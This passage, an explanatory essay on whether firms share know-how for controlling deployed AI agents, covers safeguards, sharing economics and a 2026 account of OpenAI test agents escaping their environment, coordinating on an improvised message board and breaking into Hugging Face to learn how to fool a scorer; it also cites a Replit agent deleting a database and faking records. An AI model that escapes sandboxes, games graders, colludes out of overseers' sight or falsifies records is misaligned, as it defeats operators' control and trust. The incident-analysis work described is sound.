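# Will firms hoard or share their know-how for controlling deployed AI agents?

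## What firms learn from running agents, and who holds that knowledge

Companies often investigate AI security incidents internally, and the practical lessons tend to stay inside the company. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit, made this observation in August 2026 in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group*, which introduced a draft plan for exchanging such lessons confidentially. Many of the lessons now concern AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a browser, code or email.

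Control know-how is practical knowledge of how agents fail and which safeguards prevent, detect or limit the failures. The firms that learn it could keep it as a commercial advantage, or it could become widely known. Two kinds of firm learn most of it: developers, which train the AI models that agents run on, and deployers, which use agents in their own businesses or sell them as a service. Some firms are both. Anthropic, for example, trains the Claude models and sells Claude Code, an agent that writes software.

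### Controlling a refund agent

Suppose an online shop sets up an agent to handle refunds. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* divides an agent into three parts: a language model that makes the decisions, instructions, which here include the shop's refund policy, and tools, which are other programs the model can call. When a customer writes in, the model looks up the order, decides whether the shop owes the customer money and, if so, calls the payment tool. Ordinary chatbots can get refunds wrong too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring agents, recounts how Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy in 2022 that the airline had to honour. But an agent with a payment tool would have sent the money before anybody noticed the mistake.

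The first kind of know-how is what to permit an agent to do. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a checkpoint that inspects each call an agent makes to its tools before the call goes through. The sample rule in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls* allows refunds only below $200, and only for users with the right role. The checkpoint applies this rule outside the model, so it would block a $1,000 refund even if a customer persuaded the model to issue one.

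The rule doesn't prevent ten refunds of $199. AWS's *Temporal policies* covers rules that take into account what happened earlier in a session. They can require an earlier approval, cap the number of refunds or keep the running total under a limit. AWS notes that the count restarts with each new session. A shop that wants a limit per customer therefore has to enforce it somewhere else.

Firms monitor agents to catch failures that their rules miss. Trout and colleagues note that agents often fail silently: the software keeps running but gives plausible, wrong answers. AWS's service scores a sample of live conversations and can raise an alarm when, for instance, politeness scores fall by more than 10% over eight hours. The shop can also run a new rule in a mode that only logs what it would have blocked, to see how many honest customers the rule would have turned away.

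OpenAI advises handing control to a person when an action is high-risk, such as a large refund, or when the agent has repeatedly failed to understand the customer. Human approval can also fail. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners who use agents, warns that someone who keeps clicking "approve" may be doing so because they are tired, not because they are convinced.

Recovery means stopping the agent, undoing what it did where possible, and working out what went wrong and why. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026), a guide for laboratories that let agents operate instruments, recommends logging who called each tool, the inputs and the result, and keeping a way to restore an earlier version of the software. Restoring software is easier for a shop than getting money back from a stranger. The shop may later want to raise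 the limit to $500. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that run IT systems, lists six questions to settle before giving an agent more authority, including which of its calls change anything and what triggers a rollback.

If the agent pays a fraudster $900, the shop has had an incident, an event in which an agent caused harm or crossed a limit its operator had set. If the checkpoint blocks the payment, the shop has had a near miss, an event that could have become an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions of an incident in use and finds that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the EU's AI Act count only events that did harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection, also includes near harm. Two shops that had the same events could therefore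 report different totals if they used different definitions.

### Five kinds of control know-how

After a year of running agents, the shop has gained five kinds of knowledge. Nobody has measured how well each kind transfers between firms, so the entries below are rough judgements.

| Kind | Ease of copying | What it reveals about the firm | Use on another firm's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of incidents and near misses | Easy, once released | A great deal | The lesson often applies, the raw log rarely |
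| Tests | Easy | Past failures | Good if the agents do similar work |
| Detection rules and tuned thresholds | Easy | Where the alarms stay silent | Good for the rule, poor for the number |
| Software and system designs | Easy if published | Little, if the design is general | Mostly good |
| Tacit skill of operators | Hard | Little | Uncertain |

Records are the richest kind of knowledge and the most awkward to share. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator needs, including activity logs with the prompts, the model's written reasoning and its actions, as well as documentation of the system and details of its tools. For the refund agent, those logs would include customers' messages and the shop's private instructions on whom to refund. The paper's example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract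 confidential data. Researchers reported it and Microsoft fixed it, but the public notices leave out the logs and reasoning that would show why the agent complied.

Trout and colleagues are less concerned about how sensitive the data is. They argue that much of the data on agent failures should be easier to share than data on cyberattacks, because an error rate neither helps attackers nor identifies a customer. That is fair for error rates, but a competitor learns from them only that something goes wrong, and usually needs the transcript to find out why.

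A test is a set of tasks with a way of marking the results. Copying one takes seconds, and a test built from a firm's own failures reveals those failures. But many deployers may have few tests to copy. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams and a survey of practitioners behind 86 systems in production or pilot use. It found that 75% of teams used no formal benchmarks and 74% of the systems relied mainly on people to judge the agent's work. The fieldwork ended in November 2025, so practice may have changed. Some tests also work with only one model. Teams told the researchers that their prompts, tests and surrounding code had become tied to a particular model's behaviour, and that a newer model could break the whole setup.

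Other firms can reuse the wording of a detection rule more easily than its threshold. Almost any shop could use the wording of "Flag any account with more than three refunds in a day", but the number three comes from weeks of watching false alarms and fits one shop's prices and customers. This tuning takes work. Sidhu and colleagues describe the burden that high alert volumes put on the staff who must sort true alarms from false ones. They also cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Thresholds probably also lose the most value when published, because anyone who knows that the limit is $200 can ask for $199.

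Software and system designs are the easiest kinds of know-how to transfer. AWS's rules work whatever model the agent runs on, and Cedar, the language for writing them, is open source, so AWS's competitors can use it. Much of the value seems to come from this kind of knowledge. Pan and colleagues found that teams made agents reliable mainly through the design of the whole system, for example by limiting how many steps an agent takes before a person intervenes, and much less by improving the model.

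Operators also know things they could not easily write down. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new Claude Code users let the agent run without approving each step about 20% of the time, and that by their 750th session users did so over 40% of the time. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as people learning when to step in, though it acknowledges that experienced users may simply take on harder tasks. A firm can acquire this skill by hiring an experienced user or having a trainee work beside one. It is unclear whether the skill would help in supervising an agent that handles refunds, because software is unusually easy to check by running it.

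Trout and colleagues think that data on agent risk loses its value in months rather than years because the technology changes so fast.

### Who holds which kind

Trout and colleagues report that responsible developers and deployers have detailed logs of their own systems' failures, but nobody has an equally detailed view across firms. Academic and nonprofit databases cover many firms but rely on public information, which is less detailed. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain from pooled data. However, Sidhu and colleagues, who approached the question from standards and governance, reached much the same conclusion, that no single organisation can see all the signs of harm.

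Developers come closest to a broad view of deployed agents. According to Trout and colleagues, three of them (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. But a developer sees only fragments of what its customers' agents do. Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls made by customers' agents, but it could not reliably join the calls into sessions or see whether a person checked the result afterwards. It might see a refund agent pay out $150 for a lost parcel, for example, but only the shop would learn a week later that the parcel had arrived. A developer that releases a model's weights, the files that let anyone run the model on their own machines, may see nothing at all. Matias and Zhang (2026) therefore argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that incident reporting should span the whole supply chain.

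Deployers know the outcomes, have the tuned thresholds, and employ many of the skilled operators. Cloud providers hold designs. They also run checkpoints for many deployers, so a great deal of log data passes through their systems, but whether they may study it depends on their contracts. Security vendors hold detection rules and knowledge of attacks. Trout and colleagues note that security researchers found most of the documented vulnerabilities in agents before anyone exploited them at scale.

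Claims would give insurers detailed information about agent failures at many firms, but as of March 2026 over 90% of their exposure to agent risk was in policies that do not mention AI, and many insurers had not asked their customers about it. Insurers also have a history of guarding data that might give them an edge in pricing. Government evaluators, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, have tests and test results, sometimes for models that developers have not yet released, but they see little of what happens when a business such as a shop uses an agent.

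### Agents under test and agents at work

Outsiders can learn only from what becomes public, and much of the 2026 evidence comes from agents being tested. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) covers the summer's cases, which involved models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Several took place during cybersecurity exercises, and in some the agents reached the systems of real companies.

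We can't infer much about refund agents from how often such events happen, because a model in a hacking exercise is told to break into something. Most deployed agents do more routine work. Anthropic judged that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible, although that was early in 2026 and agents have taken on more since.

The mechanism does carry over. In several of the summer's cases, the model was pursuing its assigned task and found an opening someone had left by mistake, such as a live internet connection. A refund agent with a login it does not need is in a similar position. One engineer told TechTarget that an agent can make a wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it, which is easy to picture with payments. Deployed agents have failed in comparable ways. Trout and colleagues cite a coding agent from the software firm Replit that was instructed to freeze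 all changes but deleted a live database and then faked about 4,000 records.

Tests before release also miss problems that arise in daily use, such as people growing tired of approving an agent's actions. Anthropic argues that much of what it learned about how people supervise agents could not have come from such tests.

### From secret to published

Suppose the shop discovers that fraudsters are opening a new session for each small refund. It can fix the flaw and tell nobody, or it can sell the fix, perhaps through a security vendor. It can also share what it learned with the other members of a trade group, report it to a government office, or publish it. These options are listed in order, from hoarding to sharing.

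Economists would classify the fix by whether use exhausts it and whether its owner can keep others out. One person's use exhausts a private good, such as a sandwich, and its owner can refuse to share it. Many people can use a club good without exhausting it, but only if they are members. Use doesn't exhaust a public good either, and nobody can easily keep others from it. The secret fix is not strictly a private good, since it would work as well as before if a thousand shops applied it, but rivals who applied it could use up the lead it gives. The versions that the shop sells or shares with members are club goods, a term Trout and colleagues apply to fire-rating schedules that insurers get by subscription. The published version is a public good.

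These forms of sharing don't fall in a strict order from closed to open, since a report to government may reach fewer firms than a note to a trade group. Trout and colleagues expect that much of the incident data firms must file under the EU's AI Act will go only to regulators. One firm can also share some of its know-how while selling or withholding the rest. AWS gives away the Cedar language and charges for the checkpoint that applies it. OpenAI's guide offers advice drawn from many customer deployments, but not the case records behind it.

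Much of the know-how about agents is still close to secret. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) searched public sources on 30 prominent agents and found nothing for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. Only four of the agents had published safety evaluations of the agent itself, as distinct from the underlying model. Only five had any published account of known security incidents or concerns, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that foundation models, the general-purpose models under most agents, became less transparent in 2025, while reports of AI incidents rose. Some of the blanks in the Agent Index may hide evaluations that a firm keeps to itself, and others may mean that the firm never ran any. Outsiders can't tell which, including competitors trying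 to judge whether the firm has anything worth trading for.

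## The economics of sharing with a competitor

Telling a competitor about a safeguard sometimes pays. Suppose two companies sell refund agents to online shops. One has noticed the new-session fraud and now counts refunds per customer, and the other hasn't. If the first company cares only about profit, it should share its fix when

d(s − g) + r > c

- *d* is the fall in the rival's chance of an incident once it has the know-how.
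- *s* is the harm that an incident at the rival would do to the company itself, through lost trust in agents or new rules.
- *g* is what the company would gain from customers who leave the rival after an incident.
- *r* is the value of whatever the company receives only if it contributes.
- *c* is the cost of disclosing, including legal liability, staff time and help to attackers.

A scandal at the rival could frighten shops away from refund agents altogether (a loss of s to the first company), or it could send the rival's customers to the first company (a gain of g). The net harm to the first company is s − g. Sharing changes only how likely the scandal is, so the formula multiplies s − g by d, the change in that likelihood.

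### An example with invented numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. The fix would cut the rival's chance of a serious incident this year from 10% to 4%, so d is 0.06. An incident at the rival would cost the first company $40m in lost trust and bring it $25m in new business, a net harm of $15m. Sharing the fix is therefore worth 0.06 × $15m, or $0.9m, to the first company. Disclosure costs $2m, so the company doesn't share the fix. The table shows what happens when the terms change.

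| Situation (invented figures) | d(s − g) | r | c | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company gets nothing in return | $0.9m | $0 | $2m | Hoard |
| Only contributors receive other firms' know-how, worth $1.5m | $0.9m | $1.5m | $2m | Share |
| Everybody receives that know-how | $0.9m | $0 | $2m | Hoard |
| The law protects firms that disclose | $0.9m | $0 | $0.5m | Share |

When everybody receives the know-how, the company has no reason to contribute, because it gets its $1.5m of value either way. Economists call it free-riding when a firm takes what others share and contributes nothing. If every firm does this, the sharing soon stops.

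Legal protection works in the example only because s is larger than g. If the company stood to gain $50m in new business, d(s − g) would be minus $0.6m, and the company would hoard the fix even if disclosure cost nothing. A more effective fix would then make it even less willing to share, since the fix would prevent more of the incidents from which it profits.

If the company had three rivals like this one, publishing the fix would bring it $2.7m, and it would pay most of the $2m only once. So publishing can make sense even when telling a single rival does not, unless attackers also read the publication and raise c.

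The company's decision may also be a poor one for everybody else. Suppose an incident would do $60m of harm to the rival and its customers, leaving aside the business that changes hands. Sharing would then cost $2m and prevent $6m of expected harm (6% of the combined $60m and $40m), but the first company counts only its own $0.9m benefit. The $6m excludes the $25m of business that changes hands, because the first company's gain is the rival's loss.

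Similar ideas have circulated inside AI companies for years. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) lists five conditions that make cooperation more likely. Two of them, a "shared downside" when systems fail and a "low advantage" from refusing to cooperate, resemble a high s and a low g. A third, trust that other companies will reciprocate, affects r. The essay was mostly about whether companies would take precautions, rather than whether they would share their methods with each other.

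### Selling know-how and swapping it

The company could try to sell its fix instead, but buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have it, and then they no longer need to pay for it (Arrow, 1962, *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*). This argument assumes that copying costs almost nothing and that the law gives the seller little protection. The refund fix is an extreme case, because anyone who hears "count refunds per customer, not per session" already has the whole fix.

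Arrow also argued that society does best if information is free, since an extra user costs nothing, but that nobody then has a reason to pay for discovering it. This may be less of a problem for control know-how than for inventions. A company that runs refund agents learns about fraud in the course of running them, and needs the fix for its own use. The problem is more serious for expensive tests and long research projects.

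Engineers at American steel mills got around this difficulty by trading know-how. *Cooperation Between Rivals* (von Hippel, 1988) draws on interviews, mostly by telephone, with managers at 11 firms. Ten of the firms ran minimills, which make steel from scrap. These were the four largest in the country and six picked at random. The eleventh was Quanex, included because other firms had called it an exception.

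All ten minimill firms traded technical know-how with other mills, sometimes with direct rivals. An engineer with a problem would call someone at another firm, and whoever helped could expect help later. Some mills trained their competitors' workers for free. Nobody kept a tally of favors, but managers had clear ideas about which firms they would trade with. Chaparral, one of the largest, would not open its plant to a firm that kept its own closed.

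Swapping know-how avoids much of the trouble with selling it because it happens in many small exchanges. An engineer who asks for advice soon finds out whether it works, and the one who gives it can judge from the questions whether the caller will be worth asking next time.

The model in von Hippel's chapter has two firms, each with one piece of know-how that the other lacks. A piece earns R for each firm that has it, plus an extra ΔR if only one firm has it. Two firms that swap earn 2R each, while two that keep quiet earn R + ΔR each, so swapping pays when R is greater than ΔR. With invented values of $3m for R and $1m for ΔR, each firm makes $6m by swapping and $4m by keeping quiet. A firm that takes the other's know-how and gives nothing back makes $7m and leaves the other with $3m. Cheating therefore pays better in a single exchange, but swapping pays better over years of dealing with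 the same people.

Most of the know-how the mills traded was worth little as a secret, because a competent engineer could have worked it out given time and money, but some of it was worth a lot. For several years, only one mill could roll a particular shape, and it made an extra $140 a ton. (In 1981, ordinary wire rod cost about $284 a ton to make.) The mill apparently lost this advantage when its production staff explained the method to a competitor at an industry meeting, which made its sales department furious.

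Aerospace engineers told interviewers that they traded know-how freely with competitors most of the time, stopped when an important government contract was coming up, and started again after the government had chosen a winner. The know-how was the same throughout, but before a contract a competitor had no time to work it out alone.

All of this is based on what managers and engineers reported about themselves, and von Hippel calls the evidence for the model anecdotal. Trading seemed common among makers of waferboard, a product like plywood, but rare among makers of powdered metals. Quanex, which made speciality steels, said secrecy was normal in that business.

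Much of the know-how about controlling agents looks like the know-how the mills traded, which consisted of small improvements that a competent team could find for itself. If Trout and colleagues are right that data on agent risk loses its value within months, ΔR should usually be low. But developers release new models so often that they may always be in the position of aerospace firms before a contract, when a lead of a few months is worth guarding. Safety may be a partial exception, because von Hippel suggests that rivals can benefit from sharing some information widely, such as the hazards of dioxin in the chemical industry.

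### Free-riding

Steel engineers could stop helping a colleague who never helped them. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, studied a less personal arrangement, in which two firms join an organisation for sharing security know-how but each sets its own security budget. They assume that disclosure costs nothing and that a breach at one firm neither helps nor hurts the other (s and g are both zero), so a firm can gain only from what it learns.

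If the organisation can force its members to share, both benefit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each firm would spend $10m on security by itself, and that under the agreement every dollar one firm spends is worth 50 cents to the other. In the simplest version of the model, each firm then cuts its budget to $6.67m. It gets $3.33m worth of protection from its partner, so it is as secure as before at two-thirds of the cost.

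If one firm stops sharing while the other continues, the firm that still shares learns nothing from its partner and goes back to spending $10m. The firm that stopped gets $5m worth of protection from that larger budget, so it needs to spend only $5m of its own, $1.67m less than when both shared. The other firm spends $10m whether it shares or not, so even a small cost of disclosure would make it stop too. Both firms would then be back to spending $10m.

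Gordon and colleagues conclude that firms left to themselves will share nothing. Cutting c would not help, since it is already zero in the model. Sharing hurts the firm that does it because its partner can then spend less on security, and so has less know-how to share in return. In one of their examples, a firm that receives know-how cuts its spending so far that its chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off, because it saves more on security than it expects to lose from the added risk. But a competitor that shared to prevent incidents would have made them slightly more likely, and d would be negative.

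The pessimistic result in the model of Gordon and colleagues depends on firms deciding only once how much to share. The steel engineers dealt with each other repeatedly and could punish anyone who cheated, which is a large part of why the two studies reach different results. A small group of AI developers whose safety researchers know each other may be more like the steel mills, while an exchange with hundreds of deployers, most of them strangers, may be closer to the model.

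One proposed remedy is for the information-sharing organisation to charge each member for the losses that other members suffer. Each member would also get a fixed rebate, equal to the losses the others could expect if everybody shared fully and spent the right amount on security. A firm whose silence led to a breach elsewhere would help pay for it. However, the organisation would have to know how likely each member was to suffer a breach at any level of spending, and how much a breach would cost. AI companies publish so little about their agents that they seem unlikely to hand over this information.

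The evidence available in 2003 was thin. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident. Fewer than 10% notified an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), where firms in one industry exchange security information. These figures are consistent with free-riding, but also with embarrassment or fear of lawsuits. Many companies may also not have had an ISAC they were used to dealing with, since the IT industry's was announced only in January 2001.

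### When competition encourages sharing

That model leaves out customers, but they are central in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005), which reaches nearly the opposite result. Two firms sell similar products. Each decides how much to spend on security and how much security information to share, then sets its price. Sharing is risky because details of a firm's breaches may leak and drive its customers away. But it also reassures the other firm's customers, who know their supplier is getting help and so buy more.

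Sharing with a rival can benefit a firm by increasing demand for the rival's product. The rival can then charge more, which lets the firm raise its own price without losing as many customers. Gal-Or and Ghose find that firms with more similar products share more, because price competition is fierce when customers can switch easily, and anything that softens it is especially valuable. Larger firms also share more, because they spread the benefits of security over more sales. Each firm's sharing and security spending also encourage the other to do more of both. Gordon and colleagues, by contrast, found in their simplest case that sharing led firms to spend less.

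This result depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that sharing makes the partner's customers more confident. If it made them less confident, perhaps by reminding them how often agents fail, neither firm would share anything. The second is that the cost of security doesn't depend on how much a firm sells. If it does, shared know-how lowers the rival's cost for each extra sale, so the rival can cut its price. Gal-Or and Ghose show that firms share less in that case.

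Know-how about controlling agents probably affects both costs that rise with use and one-off costs. Monitoring costs rise with use, because each extra refund an agent handles is another action for a model or a person to check. A company that explained how to monitor agents at half the cost would help its rival undercut it. If it shared a list of known failures instead, the rival would pay once to fix them, however many refunds its agent handled afterwards. Other things being equal, firms should therefore be more willing to share lists of failures than cheaper ways to monitor agents.

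Part of the firms' gain in this model comes from charging customers more. Even so, Gal-Or and Ghose find that customers and firms together are better off with sharing than without it, and that firms acting alone share too little. This holds only if the firms don't use the arrangement to fix prices, which antitrust law prohibits. Fear of an antitrust case is another part of c. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that this fear may deter AI developers from cooperating on safety even if it is mistaken.

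Both teams of economists called for proper studies of what members of sharing organisations actually do. Membership figures are a poor substitute. Gal-Or and Ghose note that InfraGard, a partnership between the FBI and businesses, grew from 277 members in October 2000 to more than 6,700 by February 2003, but a company can join and share nothing. More recently, Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) studied why self-driving car companies share so little crash data, and concluded that the companies treat safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. That finding is closer to a high g than to the favourable result for similar products.

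### The weakest firm and the best firm

The size of s depends partly on how the safety of different firms combines. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*, which builds on work by the economist Jack Hirshleifer, illustrates three possibilities with the walls of a city. In what Varian calls the weakest-link case, attackers go for the lowest point of a single wall, so the city is only as safe as its worst builder makes it. In the best-shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest matters, so its safety depends on the best builder. In the third case, the wall's strength depends on the sum of the builders' efforts.

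Each builder in the model weighs the value of a safe city against the cost of building, and decides alone. In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by building higher than the least motivated builder, so the builder with the least to gain relative to cost sets the level for everyone. In the best-shot case, the builder with the most to gain relative to cost does all the building and the others free-ride. If builders' costs vary, adding more builders makes the city less safe in the weakest-link case, because a newcomer may have less to gain relative to cost than anyone already there.

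Laboratory experiments support the claim about free-riding. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted that people would free-ride least in weakest-link games and most in best-shot games, and their results strongly confirmed this. However, companies with lawyers and shareholders may behave differently from people in a laboratory.

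Agent safety has features of both cases. Public trust and new laws probably respond to the worst incident, so they depend on the weakest firm. But discovery depends on the best firm, because once one firm invents a good test, every firm can use it.

If one bad incident anywhere would bring strict rules for all, careful firms have a selfish reason to share. A careful firm would gain little by becoming more careful, and would do better to improve the weakest firm. Sharing a ready-made test lowers that firm's safety costs, which in Varian's model leads it to make more effort. But this works only if the firm is weak because safety is expensive or unfamiliar. A firm with little to lose from an incident may not run the test even if it is free.

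Swapping also tends to keep know-how from the firms that need it most. The steel mills in von Hippel's study offered valuable know-how only to firms that could offer something similar in return. The weakest firm usually has the least to offer, so swapping could make the leading developers safer while leaving out the firm most likely to cause an incident that harms them all. Publishing reaches the weakest firm too, but the publisher gives up whatever it might have received in exchange.

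For weak links, Varian recommends a legal standard of care, under which a firm that falls short must pay for the damage. Sharing would probably help here too, since a court could hardly blame a firm for not taking a precaution that only its competitor knew about.

### Why AI firms keep safety research private

AI developers hold some research back. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become wary of publishing work that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. The article covered research in general, but developers have at least three commercial reasons to keep safety research private.

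One reason not to share is reputation, since a company that tests its models hard and publishes the results may look worse than a competitor that tests less. After Anthropic described tests in which Claude blackmailed people, many news stories treated the behaviour as a scandal about Claude. The usual reply is that publishing also builds a reputation, because customers can't give a company credit for safeguards they have never heard of. This is a better argument for publishing safeguards than for publishing failures, since a company can advertise a fix while saying little about what went wrong.

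Companies also want better products, because customers will pay for an agent that reliably does what they ask. Safety research can make models more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a safety technique and then helped make chatbots a commercial success.

Companies have little commercial reason to hoard research that only reduces the gravest risks. A shop will pay extra to avoid wrong refunds, but it has little reason to pay extra for a small reduction in the risk of a worldwide catastrophe, because nearly all of the benefit goes to other people. Unfortunately, the same finding may help with both problems, so companies may still want to keep it private. For example, an agent that uses its owner's computers for tasks nobody gave it wastes the owner's money, and its behavior may also be an early sign of something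 much more dangerous.

A company that expects the law to require a certain safeguard might also develop it secretly so that it is ready before its competitors are. This is risky because competitors may find the same method before the law takes effect. Regulators are also unlikely to require something they don't know is possible, and a published method is more likely to become the official standard. While the company keeps the safeguard secret, its competitors are running agents without it, and an incident at one of them could lead to a harsher law than the company had planned for.

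Much safety research probably goes unpublished for more mundane reasons than commercial advantage. Papers take time to write, many results are minor, and some would help attackers. These reasons all raise c, but they need different remedies than commercial motives do. A short reporting form or a private channel might be enough for a company that is too busy to publish, but neither would persuade a company that expects to profit from its competitor's next incident.

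## What AI developers disclosed after the agent breaches of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were taking a cybersecurity exam called ExploitGym, which included some problems that were probably impossible, and they were looking for ways to cheat. Over the next six weeks, the two companies and a small team of outside researchers gave several public accounts of the breach. Other incidents came to light later that year. Together, these cases show fairly well what developers tell each other when their agents fail.

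### What OpenAI's staff noticed before the breach

According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, its first chance to learn from the agents came in late May, when an internal team noticed an agent taking part in a message board that agents had improvised inside a shared software store. The team also saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to a run of ExploitGym in which agents were using the message board. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop.

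Another alarm followed on 5 July, after heavy use by the agents knocked the store out of service. This time responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, told its maker, JFrog, about the flaw the next day, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July alarm did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The know-how had not spread between teams within the firm, even though no competitor was involved. Economic models of sharing, such as the one by Gordon and colleagues, assume that a firm can pass on whatever any of its staff have learned, which OpenAI could not do in this case.

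JFrog, by contrast, learned of the software flaw within a day. Security teams have a routine for reporting flaws to suppliers, but OpenAI seems to have had none for reporting that agents leave each other notes.

### The July notices

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and published a notice on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists what the intruder reached, identifies the part of the company's systems where the attack began, and advises users to replace their access tokens. It also reports that, to the company's surprise, commercial AI providers' safeguards blocked its staff's requests for help analysing the attack, because the safeguards could not distinguish a victim studying attack commands from an attacker using them. The staff instead analysed more than 17,000 recorded events with GLM-5.2, a model they could run on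 their own machines. Hugging Face advised other firms to have such a model ready before an incident. It shared this advice freely while still assessing the damage, and competitors could act on it the same day.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm that seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Each company had held part of the evidence, and they could combine it within a day of comparing notes.

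OpenAI (2026) admitted responsibility on 21 July and called its findings preliminary. It explained that it had run the models with weakened safeguards to measure their full hacking ability, and that the models had been trying to get the exam's solutions. It also wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally, which was accurate, but the internal alarm came three days after Hugging Face's public notice.

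On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details of how the breach had happened. Four days later, OpenAI disclosed more details, including that the agents had used accounts on four other online services during the breach. It did not name the services and said it would continue to notify their owners directly. On 29 July, Hugging Face published a detailed post-mortem, to which OpenAI contributed.

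### The August reports

On 5 August OpenAI gave a last-minute talk at Black Hat, a security conference, and revealed that its agents had been leaving each other messages since May. Three weeks later it published the technical report and a shorter summary.

The summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), contains several findings that another developer could use:

- Before the breach, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These tasks accounted for 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board, so impossible tasks appear to be a strong warning sign.
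- OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags trouble, but did not run it on these tests. By OpenAI's estimate, its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.
- In a test built after the incident, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold once OpenAI added the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in ChatGPT.
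- Staff who receive the most severe kind of alert must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

A developer could adopt the 30-minute rule immediately, but copying the monitoring would be harder. OpenAI describes its monitors as very effective at flagging the incident. However, the summary gives no false-alarm rate, and a monitor tuned with hindsight to catch one incident should do well on it.

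OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to investigate. The resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out the same day as OpenAI's. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, where they had access to about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

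OpenAI's July post explained the attack as a search for solutions, but Wijk and colleagues later found that the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers within hours of setting up the board. The agents expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, so they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating. A developer that had read only the July post might have focused on securing answer keys, which would have done little to stop agents that could already produce the answers.

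The arrangement fell between publishing the records and keeping them private, since outside researchers read the records and competitors got the researchers' conclusions. OpenAI chose the dates the researchers could investigate and could remove any non-public information from the report. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, and the researchers paraphrased some of the others. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models. They also acknowledge that, while writing the report, they worried it might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future.

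Other firms probably lost more from the limits on scope than from the redactions. OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were outside the scope, and Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter post under the same title, adds that the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was too. Other firms therefore have an independent account of how the agents behaved, but only OpenAI's own account of which safeguards failed and which would have worked.

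Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, in Fortune, identifies other gaps in OpenAI's disclosures. The main one is the prompt, the instructions OpenAI gave the agents. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts that developers can rewrite, so without seeing the prompt, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its wording encouraged the agents to go so far. OpenAI did not answer Forlini's question about it. Forlini also found OpenAI's 37-page technical report much less technical than Hugging Face's shorter post-mortem, which included lines of code and evidence from its systems. Forlini's complaint that the technical report left out the messages shown at Black Hat is less serious, because the summary published with the report quotes a number of the agents' messages.

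### The wiki incident

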